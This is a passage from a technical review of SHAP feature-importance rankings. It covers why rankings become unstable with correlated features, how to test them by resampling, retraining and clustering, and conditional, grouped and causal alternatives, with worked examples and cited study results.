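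For advice to an individual, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest Baseline Shapley with a baseline row that matches the person on everything they can't change, such as age, so that those features get a value of zero. The remaining values still don't show which way to change the other features. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and a SHAP value of +2. The positive value might encourage them to raise x further, which would lower the score. It is safer to run the model on the change the person is considering, including any other features that would change with it.

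| Task | Value function that suits it | Where neither suits |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Marginal | Columns that determine each other, such as a total and its parts: treat them as a group |
| Auditing for proxies | Conditional, with the sensitive attribute included; marginal as a separate check for direct use | Proving that the model reconstructs the attribute, or that its decisions are unfair |
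| Understanding the data | Conditional, if the model is accurate | Finding causes, which takes an experiment or causal assumptions |
| Selecting features | Neither as the deciding test; conditional can suggest candidates | Deciding whether a column is redundant: retrain without it and compare accuracy |
| Advising a person what to change | Marginal, or Baseline Shapley with a suitable baseline row | Curved effects, or changes that affect other features: compute the new prediction directly |

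## Testing whether a ranking can be trusted

A ranking can put features in a misleading order even when the value function is right for the task. Misleading rankings have four main causes, and a different test reveals each one.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | The ranking answers a different question from the reader's | Keep the model and change the value function |
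| Split credit | Related columns share the importance of one factor, so each ranks too low | Score the related columns as a unit |
| Equally good models | Another training run would be as accurate but rely on different columns | Retrain with new random seeds |
| Sampling error | The calculation used too few background rows, explained rows or coalitions | Keep the model and draw new samples |

A ranking can pass one test and fail another. For the model that depends on the change in a person's income, the marginal ranking could be identical after every retraining and still put both income features above a feature that moves the predictions more.

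### Map the related features first

The first step is to compute the correlation between every pair of features and group strongly correlated features into clusters. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses an absolute correlation of 0.5 as the cut-off. Any cut-off is a convention, so the grouping is worth repeating with a different one. An average over all pairs is not enough, because it can be low even when some features are strongly correlated. For example, 50 features form 1,225 pairs, so a median correlation of 0.20 still leaves about 600 pairs above that level, and some may be far above it.

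Correlations also miss curved relations and relations among several columns, such as a total and its parts. To find these, an analyst can train a small model to predict each feature from all the others. If the model predicts a feature well, that feature belongs in a cluster with the columns the model relied on. If no feature is predictable from the rest, the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP will probably matter little, and sampling error becomes the main concern.

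### Recompute the ranking for the same model

#### New samples

The next test is to recompute the ranking with a new background sample, perhaps five times, while keeping the model and the explained rows fixed. Any change in the ranking is then sampling error.

It is important to compare ranks as well as SHAP values. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions repeatedly with different samples of 100 background rows. In a dataset of 45,000 credit records, a neural network's top feature for the same person differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. The SHAP values changed so little that a distance measure flagged almost none of these pairs. These were explanations of single predictions. An importance ranking averages over many rows, so it is usually steadier, but it can still change with the background sample.

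More background rows reduce this error. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found more consistent SHAP values and rankings with larger samples, although it tested only one dataset and one model. It suggests a pilot run with about 100 rows to estimate how large a sample is practical.

Some users instead summarise the background data with k-means, which replaces the rows with a few cluster centres. Repeated runs then agree with each other, but their result differs from the one obtained with the full training data. Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features from each method with those from the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit records, the difference exceeded their benchmark in 89% of comparisons using k-means and 6% of those using random rows.

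The number of explained rows also affects whether a ranking can be trusted. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a test that checks whether the top feature's lead over every lower one is too large for sampling error to explain. It then does the same for the second feature and so on, stopping at the first failure. They applied it to single predictions of a neural network trained on German credit data. In more than a quarter of cases, the test could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level.

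They also give a formula for the sample size needed to separate two features with importances I₁ and I₂:

n = (1.96 / (I₁ − I₂))² × (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual scores. If the importances are 0.50 and 0.45 and both standard deviations are 0.4, the ranking needs about 490 explained rows. The formula treats the two scores as independent. In a SHAP ranking they come from the same rows, so it's more accurate to subtract one absolute SHAP value from the other in each row and use the variance of that difference in place of s₁² + s₂².

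#### Another value function

The analyst can then keep the samples fixed and change the value function. If the marginal and conditional rankings agree, dependence between the features has little effect on the order. If they disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, and the choice between them depends on the task. For a linear model, this test only requires changing the masker from Independent to Impute. Switching between TreeExplainer's two settings does not test the same thing, because path-dependent values are not conditional values.

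The effect of changing the background data can be mistaken for an effect of correlation between features. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained one neural network on two unrelated features and another on two features with a covariance of 0.5. The SHAP values for the second network were smaller. But when the researchers recalculated them using the unrelated data as the background, they looked essentially the same as the first network's. The smaller values came from comparing the second network's predictions with a different average, not from a difference in what it had learned. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same background rows.

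### Retrain the model and count the swaps

For this test, the analyst trains perhaps 20 models that differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. The analyst then ranks the features for each model and compares the order of every pair of features within a cluster. The swap rate is the share of models that put a pair in its less common order. Its maximum is 50%, which means the models are evenly split on the order.

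By default, XGBoost trains every tree on all the rows and columns, so changing the seed has no effect on the model. Caraker and colleagues got identical rankings from 50 models trained this way. The test therefore needs random subsampling or a different sample of training rows for each model. The explained rows should stay the same. In data on breast tumours, 162 of 435 feature pairs had swap rates above 10% when each seed had its own split of training and test rows, compared with 102 when the split was fixed.

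Swaps are common only when two features are both correlated and similar in importance. In the tumour data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and a swap rate of 48%. In a set of Lending Club loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

Retraining a model can change its ranking much more than resampling the background data does. Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of the tumour feature pairs had swap rates above 10% across 20 neural networks. When they kept one network and changed only its background rows, the share of pairs above 10% was 11% with 50 rows and 4% with 200. But Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually mattered more on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while background sampling mattered more on those with about 45,000.

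#### Measuring agreement

A common summary of two rankings is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n features without ties it is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. With many unimportant features, this number can hide disagreement at the top. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether shipments went by air or by surface transport. They repeated the training 100 times and computed SHAP rankings for the first 20 runs. Over all 47 features, the linear model had the most stable ranking, with an average coefficient of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree models. But the tree models were the most consistent about their top five features.

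Different types of model disagreed more. A typical pair shared only about three of their top five features, even though the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other and their full rankings had coefficients of 0.83 to 0.98. Someone who needs a short list of important features should therefore check that list directly.

#### Why boosted trees favour one of two similar features

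Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this magnifies an arbitrary early choice. Suppose features A and B are nearly identical and the first tree happens to split on A. The split removes part of what both could explain, but A fits the remaining errors slightly better than B does, so later trees tend to choose A again. With another random seed, they could choose B more often instead.

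A larger model makes rankings less stable. At a correlation of 0.9, repeated rankings from a single model with about 15,000 trees had a stability score of 0.938, compared with 0.958 for the usual practice of choosing the best single model. Averaging over independently trained models raised the score to about 0.977. The gap was far wider on the tumour data, where the best single model scored 0.376 and the paper's averaging method scored 0.925. Retraining with new seeds and averaging scored 0.862.

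### A theorem about rankings of similar features

Caraker and colleagues prove that no method can remove this instability and still put every feature in order. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it orders the features by their importance in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

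By the theorem, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if feature A is more important than feature B in one possible model and less important in another. This is because a complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say A above B. If the ranking is stable, it also puts A above B for the second model. But B is more important in that model, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

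This argument does not depend on SHAP or the independence assumption, but correlation between features makes such pairs of models likely. If two features play the same role in the data, swapping them in a model produces another model that is just as accurate. When the training procedure favors neither feature, each ranks first half the time, which is why the maximum swap rate is 50%.

The theorem applies when someone retrains the model or treats the ranking as a fact about the data. It does not prevent anyone from explaining a single deployed model, whose ranking is fixed. The theorem also concerns only the order of the features, so when two features swap places, the swap counts the same whether the difference in their importance is small or large.

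The theorem also applies to conditional SHAP if the two features have equal effects and the same causal position. However, the paper's experiment used the library's "interventional" setting, which returns marginal values, so it did not measure how often conditional rankings swap. In the earlier example with near-duplicate columns, conditional SHAP gave the two columns almost equal importance in every model, so a swap would have changed very little.

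#### How common unstable rankings are

To estimate how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a swap rate of more than 10%. The survey counted swaps anywhere in the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the "most important feature". The share of datasets with such a pair was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Part of that difference is expected because more features form more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to be counted.

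The paper calls 68% a conservative estimate, because a pair with a true swap rate of 10% would cross the threshold only about a third of the time with 20 models. But the estimate could also be too high, because a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one crossing would be 79%. The survey shows that swaps between related features are common, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the threshold and the number of pairs.

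#### What the ensemble remedy gives up

DASH, a proposed remedy, averages each feature's importance over many independently trained models, typically 25. It treats features as tied if the average gap in their importance is too small to be statistically significant. The deployed model and its predictions don't change.

In exchange, the user loses the order within each tied group. For five similar features, DASH reports none of the 120 possible orders. The average also doesn't describe any particular model. Suppose half the models use only x1 and the other half use only its near-duplicate x2. The average gives both equal importance, although no model uses both. A developer debugging the deployed model needs that model's own SHAP values, and Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting them alongside the average with a warning.

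Averaging importances across models can also split credit between near-duplicate features. In the earlier example, a model that used x1 but not its near-duplicate x2 gave x1 an importance of 0.96, ranking it above x3 at 0.80. Averaging these importances with those from models that used x2 instead gives x1 and x2 about 0.48 each, so both rank below x3.

Averaging over 25 models may not be enough, because the perimeter and area of tumours still had a swap rate of 30% at that number. The paper reports a rate of zero for averages of 50, but the study used only 50 models, so there was probably just one such average. The paper's own formula puts the number needed for this pair at about 120.

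The significance test also needs care because it concerns the average across models, not a single model. With 25 models, a pair of features that barely passes the test has a swap rate of about 35% by the paper's formula, although the paper's rule of thumb gives about 2.5%. Anyone who reports the test result should also report the swap rate.

### Score each cluster as a unit

A cluster's score is the mean absolute value of its members' summed SHAP values, as in the earlier examples that combined x1 and x2. Comparing this score across the retrained models shows whether the instability is only within the cluster. Across the three near-duplicate models, the marginal importance of x1 more than tripled, while the pair's hardly changed.

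- **The members swap but the cluster keeps its rank:** the cluster's rank is reliable, and the order of its members is not.
- **The cluster ranks well above each member:** the individual ranking has split the credit for a shared factor.
- **The cluster scores well below its largest member:** the members' effects cancel, as in the model with two incomes.
- **The cluster's rank also changes:** the grouping may have left out a related column, or the models may really rely on different factors.

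Adding SHAP values together does not always recover the values that a model without the extra columns would have given. Barr and colleagues added two redundant columns, made from combinations of the useful ones, and two columns of random numbers to a dataset. When they trained a new neural network on it, the sums of its SHAP values did not match the values from the original network. The random columns can also serve as a baseline for the ranking, since any feature that ranks below them deserves further scrutiny.

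### Perturb and drop the top features

The final tests compare a top-ranked feature with the feature most correlated with it. Perturbing a feature, by replacing its values while keeping the model fixed, shows whether the model uses it. Dropping the feature and retraining the model shows whether the other features contain the same information.

Balfaqih and Arief set the top five features of each freight model to their averages. This changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for randomly chosen features. Most of the features could only be 0 or 1, so their averages were impossible values. The researchers therefore repeated the test with values drawn from other shipments and found similar changes of 19.3 points for the top features and 5.9 for the random ones.

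This is good evidence that the models used the features at the top of their rankings, but most of the 47 features barely mattered, so random features were a weak comparison. Both replacement schemes also ignore the relations between features, as marginal SHAP does, so they favour marginal rankings. A harder test is to perturb the feature most closely correlated with a top feature. If the predictions hardly change, the model relies on the top feature and not on its correlate. To keep the rows realistic, the analyst can swap a feature's values only between rows where the correlate has similar values.

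Dropping features answers a different question. Suppose the outcome is 1.2·x1 + x3 plus random noise with a variance of 1. As before, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99 and x3 is independent of both. The best linear model then has the following errors:

| Columns removed before retraining | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| x1 | 1.03 |
| x2 | 1.00 |
| x1 and x2 | 2.44 |
| x3 | 2.00 |

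Removing x1 alone barely reduces the model's performance, because x2 can replace it. Removing both reduces it more than removing x3 does, so the first three rows alone could mislead a reader into thinking that neither column matters. The test should therefore drop the top feature alone, its correlate alone, and then both. If performance falls only when both are removed, the columns are substitutes, and the ranking can't show which of them matters in the data.

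### The experiment by Bank of England staff

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes an experiment that seems to show SHAP failing even for mildly correlated features. Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank's model review division, generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

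One study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. It compared each ranking of the top 10 features with the order of the true coefficients, and repeated the process 500 times. With independent features, the rankings matched the true order almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median Spearman coefficient between the two orders typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the coefficient was negative in some runs.

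The experiment scores how well a ranking recovers the coefficients that generated the data. A ranking can be wrong because the fitted model differs from the data's true formula or because the explanation misrepresents the fitted model. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* calls the first "model error" and distinguishes it from the error in estimating a fitted model's importances. The Bank staff's scores combine both kinds of error.

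Linear regression helps to separate them. As shown earlier, its marginal SHAP ranking depends only on the fitted coefficients and the spread of each feature, not on correlations. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures the loss of accuracy, is nearly as simple. For a well-fitted linear model, shuffling raises the mean squared error by about twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The post presents the fall in agreement as general and does not exempt linear regression. If agreement fell there too, something other than the independence assumption in marginal SHAP must be responsible. There are at least three candidates:

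- **Estimation error.** Correlation makes individual coefficients harder to estimate. According to a standard formula that Caraker and colleagues cite, the estimated difference between two coefficients has a variance of at least 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 50,000 rows, a correlation of 0.9 and σ = 1, the typical error is about 0.02, which would swap only features with almost equal coefficients. If σ were 10, it would be 0.2. The post does not give the noise level.
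- **Feature scale.** SHAP ranks a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 above one with a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A ranking by coefficients alone reverses them. This could explain the fall only if the features' spreads were more unequal in the correlated dataset, and the post does not report them.
- **The top-10 cut.** Spearman's coefficient is sensitive when the list is short. If the top feature drops to tenth place and the other nine each move up one, the coefficient is 0.45 over 10 features. Over all 50 features, the same change leaves it at 0.996.

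A simple check would compare the linear regression's SHAP ranking with its fitted coefficients, each multiplied by the feature's mean absolute distance from its average. If these agree, SHAP has described the model correctly, and any remaining gap comes from the fit or from how the experiment scored it. For the other three models, split credit and equally good models are also plausible causes. The type of SHAP explainer, which the post does not name, could also matter.

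Cickovic and Serafino conclude that such methods make it harder to identify what is "genuinely driving a model's behaviour". Their experiment instead supports the conclusion that a ranking can be a poor guide to what drives the outcome in the data. It does not show that a correlation of 0.20 is enough to cause the problem, because the dataset also contained some stronger relations. They suggest relying less on feature attribution and examining how a model's output responds to "what if" changes in its inputs. They write that attribution would be useful only if analysts grouped related variables and reported importance for each group, which analysts rarely do now. The cluster test above shows when such grouping changes the ranking.

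## Computing importance with dependence taken into account

An analyst can make a ranking reflect dependence between features by changing how SHAP fills in absent features, which features it scores together, or which feature orderings it includes. All three options change what SHAP measures, while other methods only compute the marginal values faster.

### Estimating conditional values

Kernel SHAP assumes independence only when it fills in values for the absent features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* keeps the rest of the method but draws those values from an estimate of their distribution given the known values. It offers three basic ways to make that estimate.

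Suppose we know that an apartment has an area of 50 square metres, but not how many rooms it has. In this example, the apartments in the data have a mean area of 90 square metres (standard deviation 40) and a mean of 3.5 rooms (standard deviation 1.5), and the correlation between area and number of rooms is 0.9.

The Gaussian method treats all the features as jointly normal, so it needs only their means and covariances. Given the known values x_S, the absent features have

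mean = μ_A + Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_AA − Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SA

where μ stands for means, Σ for blocks of the covariance matrix, and A and S for the absent and known features. For the apartment, the mean is 3.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 × (50 − 90)/40 = 2.15 rooms, with a standard deviation of 0.65. The method draws many values from this distribution, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. Some of the draws are impossible, such as 1.7 rooms.

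The copula method converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, applies the Gaussian method on that scale, and converts the draws back to values that occur in the data. It still assumes Gaussian dependence between features, so it can misjudge the relationship between two features that are closely related only when both have low values.

The empirical method uses training rows that resemble the case:

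1. Measure the distance D from the case to every training row, using only the known features and allowing for their spread and correlations.
2. Give each row the weight exp(−D²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, an apartment of 54 square metres gets a weight of 0.61, one of 60 gets 0.04 and one of 90 gets practically none.
3. Keep the rows with the largest weights until they account for, say, 90% of the total.
4. Copy the absent values from each of these rows into the case, run the model and take the weighted average.

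A small σ keeps only close matches, but the average may then depend on very few rows. A very large σ weights all rows equally, which gives marginal SHAP again. The researchers either chose σ with a statistical criterion, which is slow, or fixed it at 0.1.

Close matches become rare as the number of known features grows, so the researchers also combined the methods. They used the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones.

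#### Results on simulated and real data

They tested the methods on simulated data, where they could calculate the correct conditional values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the new methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP when the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally best for normal features, and the empirical method was best when the data formed two separate clusters. The next table gives the errors for an XGBoost model with ten skewed features.

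| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| Path-dependent SHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian | 0.199 |

The correct answers here are conditional values, so the figure for Kernel SHAP mainly reflects how far marginal values are from conditional ones, not how well Kernel SHAP computes marginal values. The path-dependent result matters more to anyone who uses that method as a substitute for conditional SHAP, because its values were barely closer to the conditional ones than Kernel SHAP's were.

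The researchers also explained an XGBoost model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. Kernel SHAP and the combined method gave similar values for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different values for the maximum balance of the current account, which was related to many other features.

They then sorted the features into 12 groups and added up the SHAP values in each. For both customers they present, the two methods ranked the groups very differently. For one customer, the group that lowered the probability of default most under Kernel SHAP raised it most under the combined method. The example shows that the choice of method can reverse an individual explanation, but the correct values are unknown for real data, and two customers are too few to show how an importance ranking would change.

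#### Regression and tabular foundation models

Another approach uses regression instead of estimating distributions. The conditional average of a model's output is the best prediction of that output from the known features, as measured by squared error. An analyst can therefore train a separate regression for each coalition to predict the model's output from that coalition's features. For 10 features, this takes 1,022 regressions.

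*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026) uses TabPFN for these regressions. TabPFN is a neural network trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It makes predictions from a new table without further training.

The study used a score that can be calculated without knowing the correct SHAP values. It is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated v(S), over all coalitions and test rows. A lower score is better, but even a perfect estimate usually scores above zero, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction.

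| Dataset | Features | Model explained | Assuming independence | Best method without TabPFN | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numeric | 7 | Smooth | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all | 8 | Smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Linear | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult | 14 | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

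On the full abalone data, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the next-best method about 12 hours. TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the other methods on ordinary processors, so the times are not directly comparable. On the diabetes data, ordinary linear regressions took two seconds and scored almost the same as TabPFN, which took more than 12 minutes.

The paper describes TabPFN as "slightly worse" than tree-based regressions on the last two datasets. That is fair for the Adult data but understates the gap on the wine data, where random forests scored 0.071 and TabPFN's separate regressions scored between 0.129 and 0.145, depending on the version. Assuming independence also scored 0.145. Random forests probably did better because the model they were approximating was also a random forest. The paper endorses earlier advice to choose a regression that resembles the model. An analyst can also compute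 the score for several methods on their own data and choose the method with the lowest score.

#### Software

The R package shapr was first written to implement the Gaussian, copula and empirical methods. Its Python version, shaprpy, runs the R package in the background. Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute, maintains shaprpy, and its changelog dates version 0.4.3 to January 2026. Since version 0.4.0, users have been able to export results to the SHAP library's plots, so an existing bar chart can show conditional values instead.

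In Python, shapiq includes the Gaussian and copula methods and a generative conditional method. It also has one for explaining TabPFN models themselves.

### Faster estimates and changed quantities

Leverage SHAP, for example, changes only the speed of the computation. Lee and colleagues explain that it chooses coalitions differently from Kernel SHAP. If it fills in the absent features in the same way, the two methods approach the same values as the number of coalitions grows, so switching to it doesn't change how the ranking treats correlation.

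*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling method that selects coalitions of highly correlated features less often, then reweights the coalitions to restore the usual Shapley weights. The method does not belong in this category because its sampling changes the speed and random error of the estimate but not the quantity being estimated.

However, Corr-SHAP also changes the value function by replacing the absent features with their expected values given the known ones, using the Gaussian formula above. For a linear model with normal features, the result is conditional SHAP. For other models, it can differ from both conditional and marginal SHAP, because the prediction for an average row may not equal the average prediction over many rows.

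El Hamdi and colleagues tested Corr-SHAP on data with four nearly identical features, where the outcome depended only on the first. Corr-SHAP divided the importance among all four, while the other methods gave most of it to one or two. The researchers count this concentration as a fault. It would be correct for marginal SHAP if the model relied mainly on those one or two features, but they don't report which features the model used.

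They also say that Corr-SHAP's values closely match Kernel SHAP's, because the median ratio was 1.00 on all four datasets. But the median ratio can be 1 even if the two methods rank the features differently, so this result doesn't show that Corr-SHAP is a faster way to reproduce a Kernel SHAP ranking.

### Scoring related features as a group

The simplest way to score related features together is to add up their SHAP values, as in the mortgage study.

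Another way is to treat the whole group as one feature, so that its columns are always known or absent together. For the mortgage model, putting the 28 features into 12 groups cuts the number of coalitions from about 268 million to 4,096. Grouping also prevents marginal SHAP from combining values from different rows within a group. For example, if rooms and bathrooms form a group, both numbers always come from the same apartment. Values from different groups can still form unrealistic combinations.

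Owen values give each feature its own score but count only the orders in which the features in a group are added one after another. Suppose a model adds 12 points to a risk score if a loan is large and at least one of two nearly identical columns, A and B, records a low income. The applicant meets all three conditions, and the single background row meets none.

| Grouping | A | B | Large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
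| None (ordinary SHAP) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A with B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A with the loan | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B with the loan | 0 | 3 | 9 |

In each order, the 12 points go to the feature that completes the combination. Without groups, the loan completes it in four of the six orders, so its average is 8 points. If A and B must stay together, four orders remain, and the loan completes the combination in two of them, so its average is 6 points.

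The income columns' values add up to 4 without grouping and 6 with it. The columns would also get 6 if the analyst treated them as one feature. Adding up ordinary SHAP values therefore does not always give the same result as scoring a group as a unit. For marginal SHAP, the two results can differ only if the model has interactions.

In the last two rows, the clustering puts a feature in the wrong group. One of the income columns then gets no importance, although the model treats both the same way.

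The library's Partition masker builds a tree of feature groups by repeated merging, starting with the closest features. Users can also provide their own clustering. The default distance measure, which comes from SciPy, is 1 minus the correlation, so two features with a correlation of −0.9 are 1.9 apart and usually end up in different branches, even though each strongly predicts the other.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* measures the distance between two features as 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation, so strongly correlated features are grouped together whether the correlation is positive or negative. It also recommends clustering the features once for the whole dataset, because separate groups for each person would make explanations hard to compare. It notes that other distances and clustering methods may suit other applications better. Anyone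 who publishes a grouped ranking should therefore list the groups and check whether another reasonable clustering changes the order.

### Using knowledge of causes

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* applies asymmetric Shapley values to data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer. These values count only the feature orders that put causes before their effects. Genes may influence the stage of the disease, which then helps to predict relapse. Removing the genes from the model may hardly reduce accuracy, because the stage contains much of the same information.

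With genes, stage and age as the features, only three of the six orders put genes before stage:

- genes, stage, age
- genes, age, stage
- age, genes, stage

The value for stage is therefore 1/3 of its contribution when only the genes are known plus 2/3 of its contribution when both the genes and age are known. The analyst doesn't have to say how age relates to the genes or to stage.

Causal Shapley values count all the feature orders and use the other repair described earlier, in which setting a feature also changes the features it affects. Lee and colleagues note that these values rely on a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which.

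A two-feature example shows how much the assumptions matter. The model returns the disease stage and ignores the other feature, a gene score. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8.

| Method | Assumption | Importance of gene score | Importance of stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None about causes | 0 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | None about causes | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Asymmetric | Genes affect stage | 0.64 | 0.48 |
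| Asymmetric | Stage affects genes | 0 | 0.80 |
| Causal | Genes affect stage | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Causal | Stage affects genes, or something else affects both | 0 | 0.80 |

The gene score ranks first only with asymmetric values and the assumption that genes affect stage. In the gene study's similar simulation with four features, genes were half as important as stage with ordinary conditional values and twice as important with asymmetric ones. The data can't show which causal direction is right, so that assumption has to come from experiments, the timing of events or expert knowledge.

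Norsk Regnesentral's changelog lists tests of causal ordering in shaprpy and a setting for confounding, which occurs when something else affects several features.

### Using exact rules from a database

Some features determine others by an exact rule, as an applicant's age determines their life stage. Lee and colleagues developed RelShap for such cases. It looks for rules in the database's design, the query that produced the table, and the data itself. If the known features determine an absent one, RelShap fills in the value the rule requires. By default, it draws the remaining features as marginal SHAP does.

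The test used a model whose predictions for real applicants depended only on whether age was above 50. The model added arbitrary amounts to its predictions for impossible combinations of age and life stage. The table shows the share of coalitions that produced an impossible combination.

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
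| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap gave age the larger value for every applicant, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first. The test favors RelShap because the only misleading predictions came from breaking a rule that RelShap enforces. The test doesn't show that RelShap handles ordinary correlation, such as that between income and rent. By default, RelShap treats such correlation the same way marginal SHAP does.

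RelShap also needs a person to check the rules. In a small table where every applicant has a different income, income appears to determine all the other columns. Such false rules would distort the SHAP values. Finding the rules took less than 12 seconds for seven of the nine datasets and about eight minutes for the slowest.

RelShap can also save time by reusing results. If age determines life stage, the coalition of age alone gives the same result as the coalition of both, so the model needs to evaluate only one of them. This shortcut doesn't change the SHAP values.

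### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Gnasso, in September 2026, provided confidence intervals for a conditional importance score. The score is not the mean absolute SHAP value. It starts from how well each coalition predicts the model's output:

V(S) = −E[ (f(X) − v(S))² ]

and applies Shapley's formula to V. The scores of all the features add up to the variance of the model's predictions. For a linear model with independent, standardised features, each score is the squared coefficient, which gives the same order as mean absolute SHAP values if the features are normal.

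The estimate of v(S) contains random error, so squaring its difference from f(X) would make V look worse than it is. Gnasso's method therefore estimates v(S) twice, from separate sets of draws, and multiplies the two differences from f(X). The random errors are independent, so they cancel out on average. The method also uses separate rows to estimate the features' distribution and to compute the scores.

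On data about the strength of concrete, with 800 rows and eight features, Gnasso's estimates and standard errors give these approximate 95% intervals:

| Feature | Importance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 108 | 97 to 119 |
| Cement | 65 | 54 to 75 |
| Water | 38 | 33 to 44 |
| Coarse aggregate | 7.7 | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Ash | 5.3 | 2.8 to 7.7 |

The order of the top three features is fairly certain because their intervals are far apart, but the order of the last two is uncertain because their intervals overlap. All eight features scored significantly above zero, which shows that each carries information about the predictions but doesn't establish their order.

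A significant score doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In one simulation, the model ignored a feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with one it used, and the ignored feature's score was significant in all 60 runs.

The intervals are unreliable for nearly identical features. With independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of simulations. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68% for the two correlated features, and more data did not help. Gnasso recommends grouping such features or estimating the standard error by resampling. The intervals also apply to only one trained model, so they don't reflect how retraining could change the scores.

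### Finding redundant features

*MinShap* replaces the average in Shapley's formula with the minimum to find features that add nothing once the others are known. In the earlier chain, only X3 influences the outcome directly. X3 explains between 1 and 3 units of the variance across the six possible feature orders, so its minimum is 1. X1 and X2 each explain nothing in at least one order, so their minimum is 0 and MinShap keeps only X3.

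MinShap assumes that a feature which adds nothing to a small set of features will add nothing to a larger one. Interactions can violate this assumption. If the outcome is the product of two independent features that are each −1 or 1, neither explains anything alone, so MinShap would reject both even though together they determine the outcome.

The test can also reject both of two identical columns, because each adds nothing once the other is known. An analyst should therefore remove one column at a time and rerun the test after each removal.

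In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 rows, MinShap selected features more accurately than three established methods. Its selections were also more consistent than those of a method that drops one feature at a time. On a scale where 1 means the same selection every time, MinShap scored 0.98 and the other method scored 0.71 for the first of four test models. Their scores were closer for the second, at 0.78 and 0.74.

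The selection takes a lot of computation, since 50 orderings of 20 features can require training up to 1,000 models. It also measures how well features predict the outcome, so it doesn't explain an existing model.

### Whether these methods scale

Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England argue that the conditional and causal versions of SHAP do not scale. This is true of methods that evaluate every coalition, because each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. On the Adult data, which has 14 features, the fastest accurate version of TabPFN took about 11 hours to explain 162 people. With 20 features, there would be 64 times as many coalitions, and the same calculation could take about a month.

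Methods that sample coalitions avoid this doubling. Gnasso considers conditional importance practical for dozens of features and computationally demanding from about 100, and recommends grouping features beyond a few hundred. The 50 features in the Bank staff's experiment would be manageable by that estimate, but it comes from counting computing steps, and Gnasso's experiments had at most eight features. The largest part of the computation grows with the cube of the number of features, so going from 8 to 50 multiplies it by about 240.

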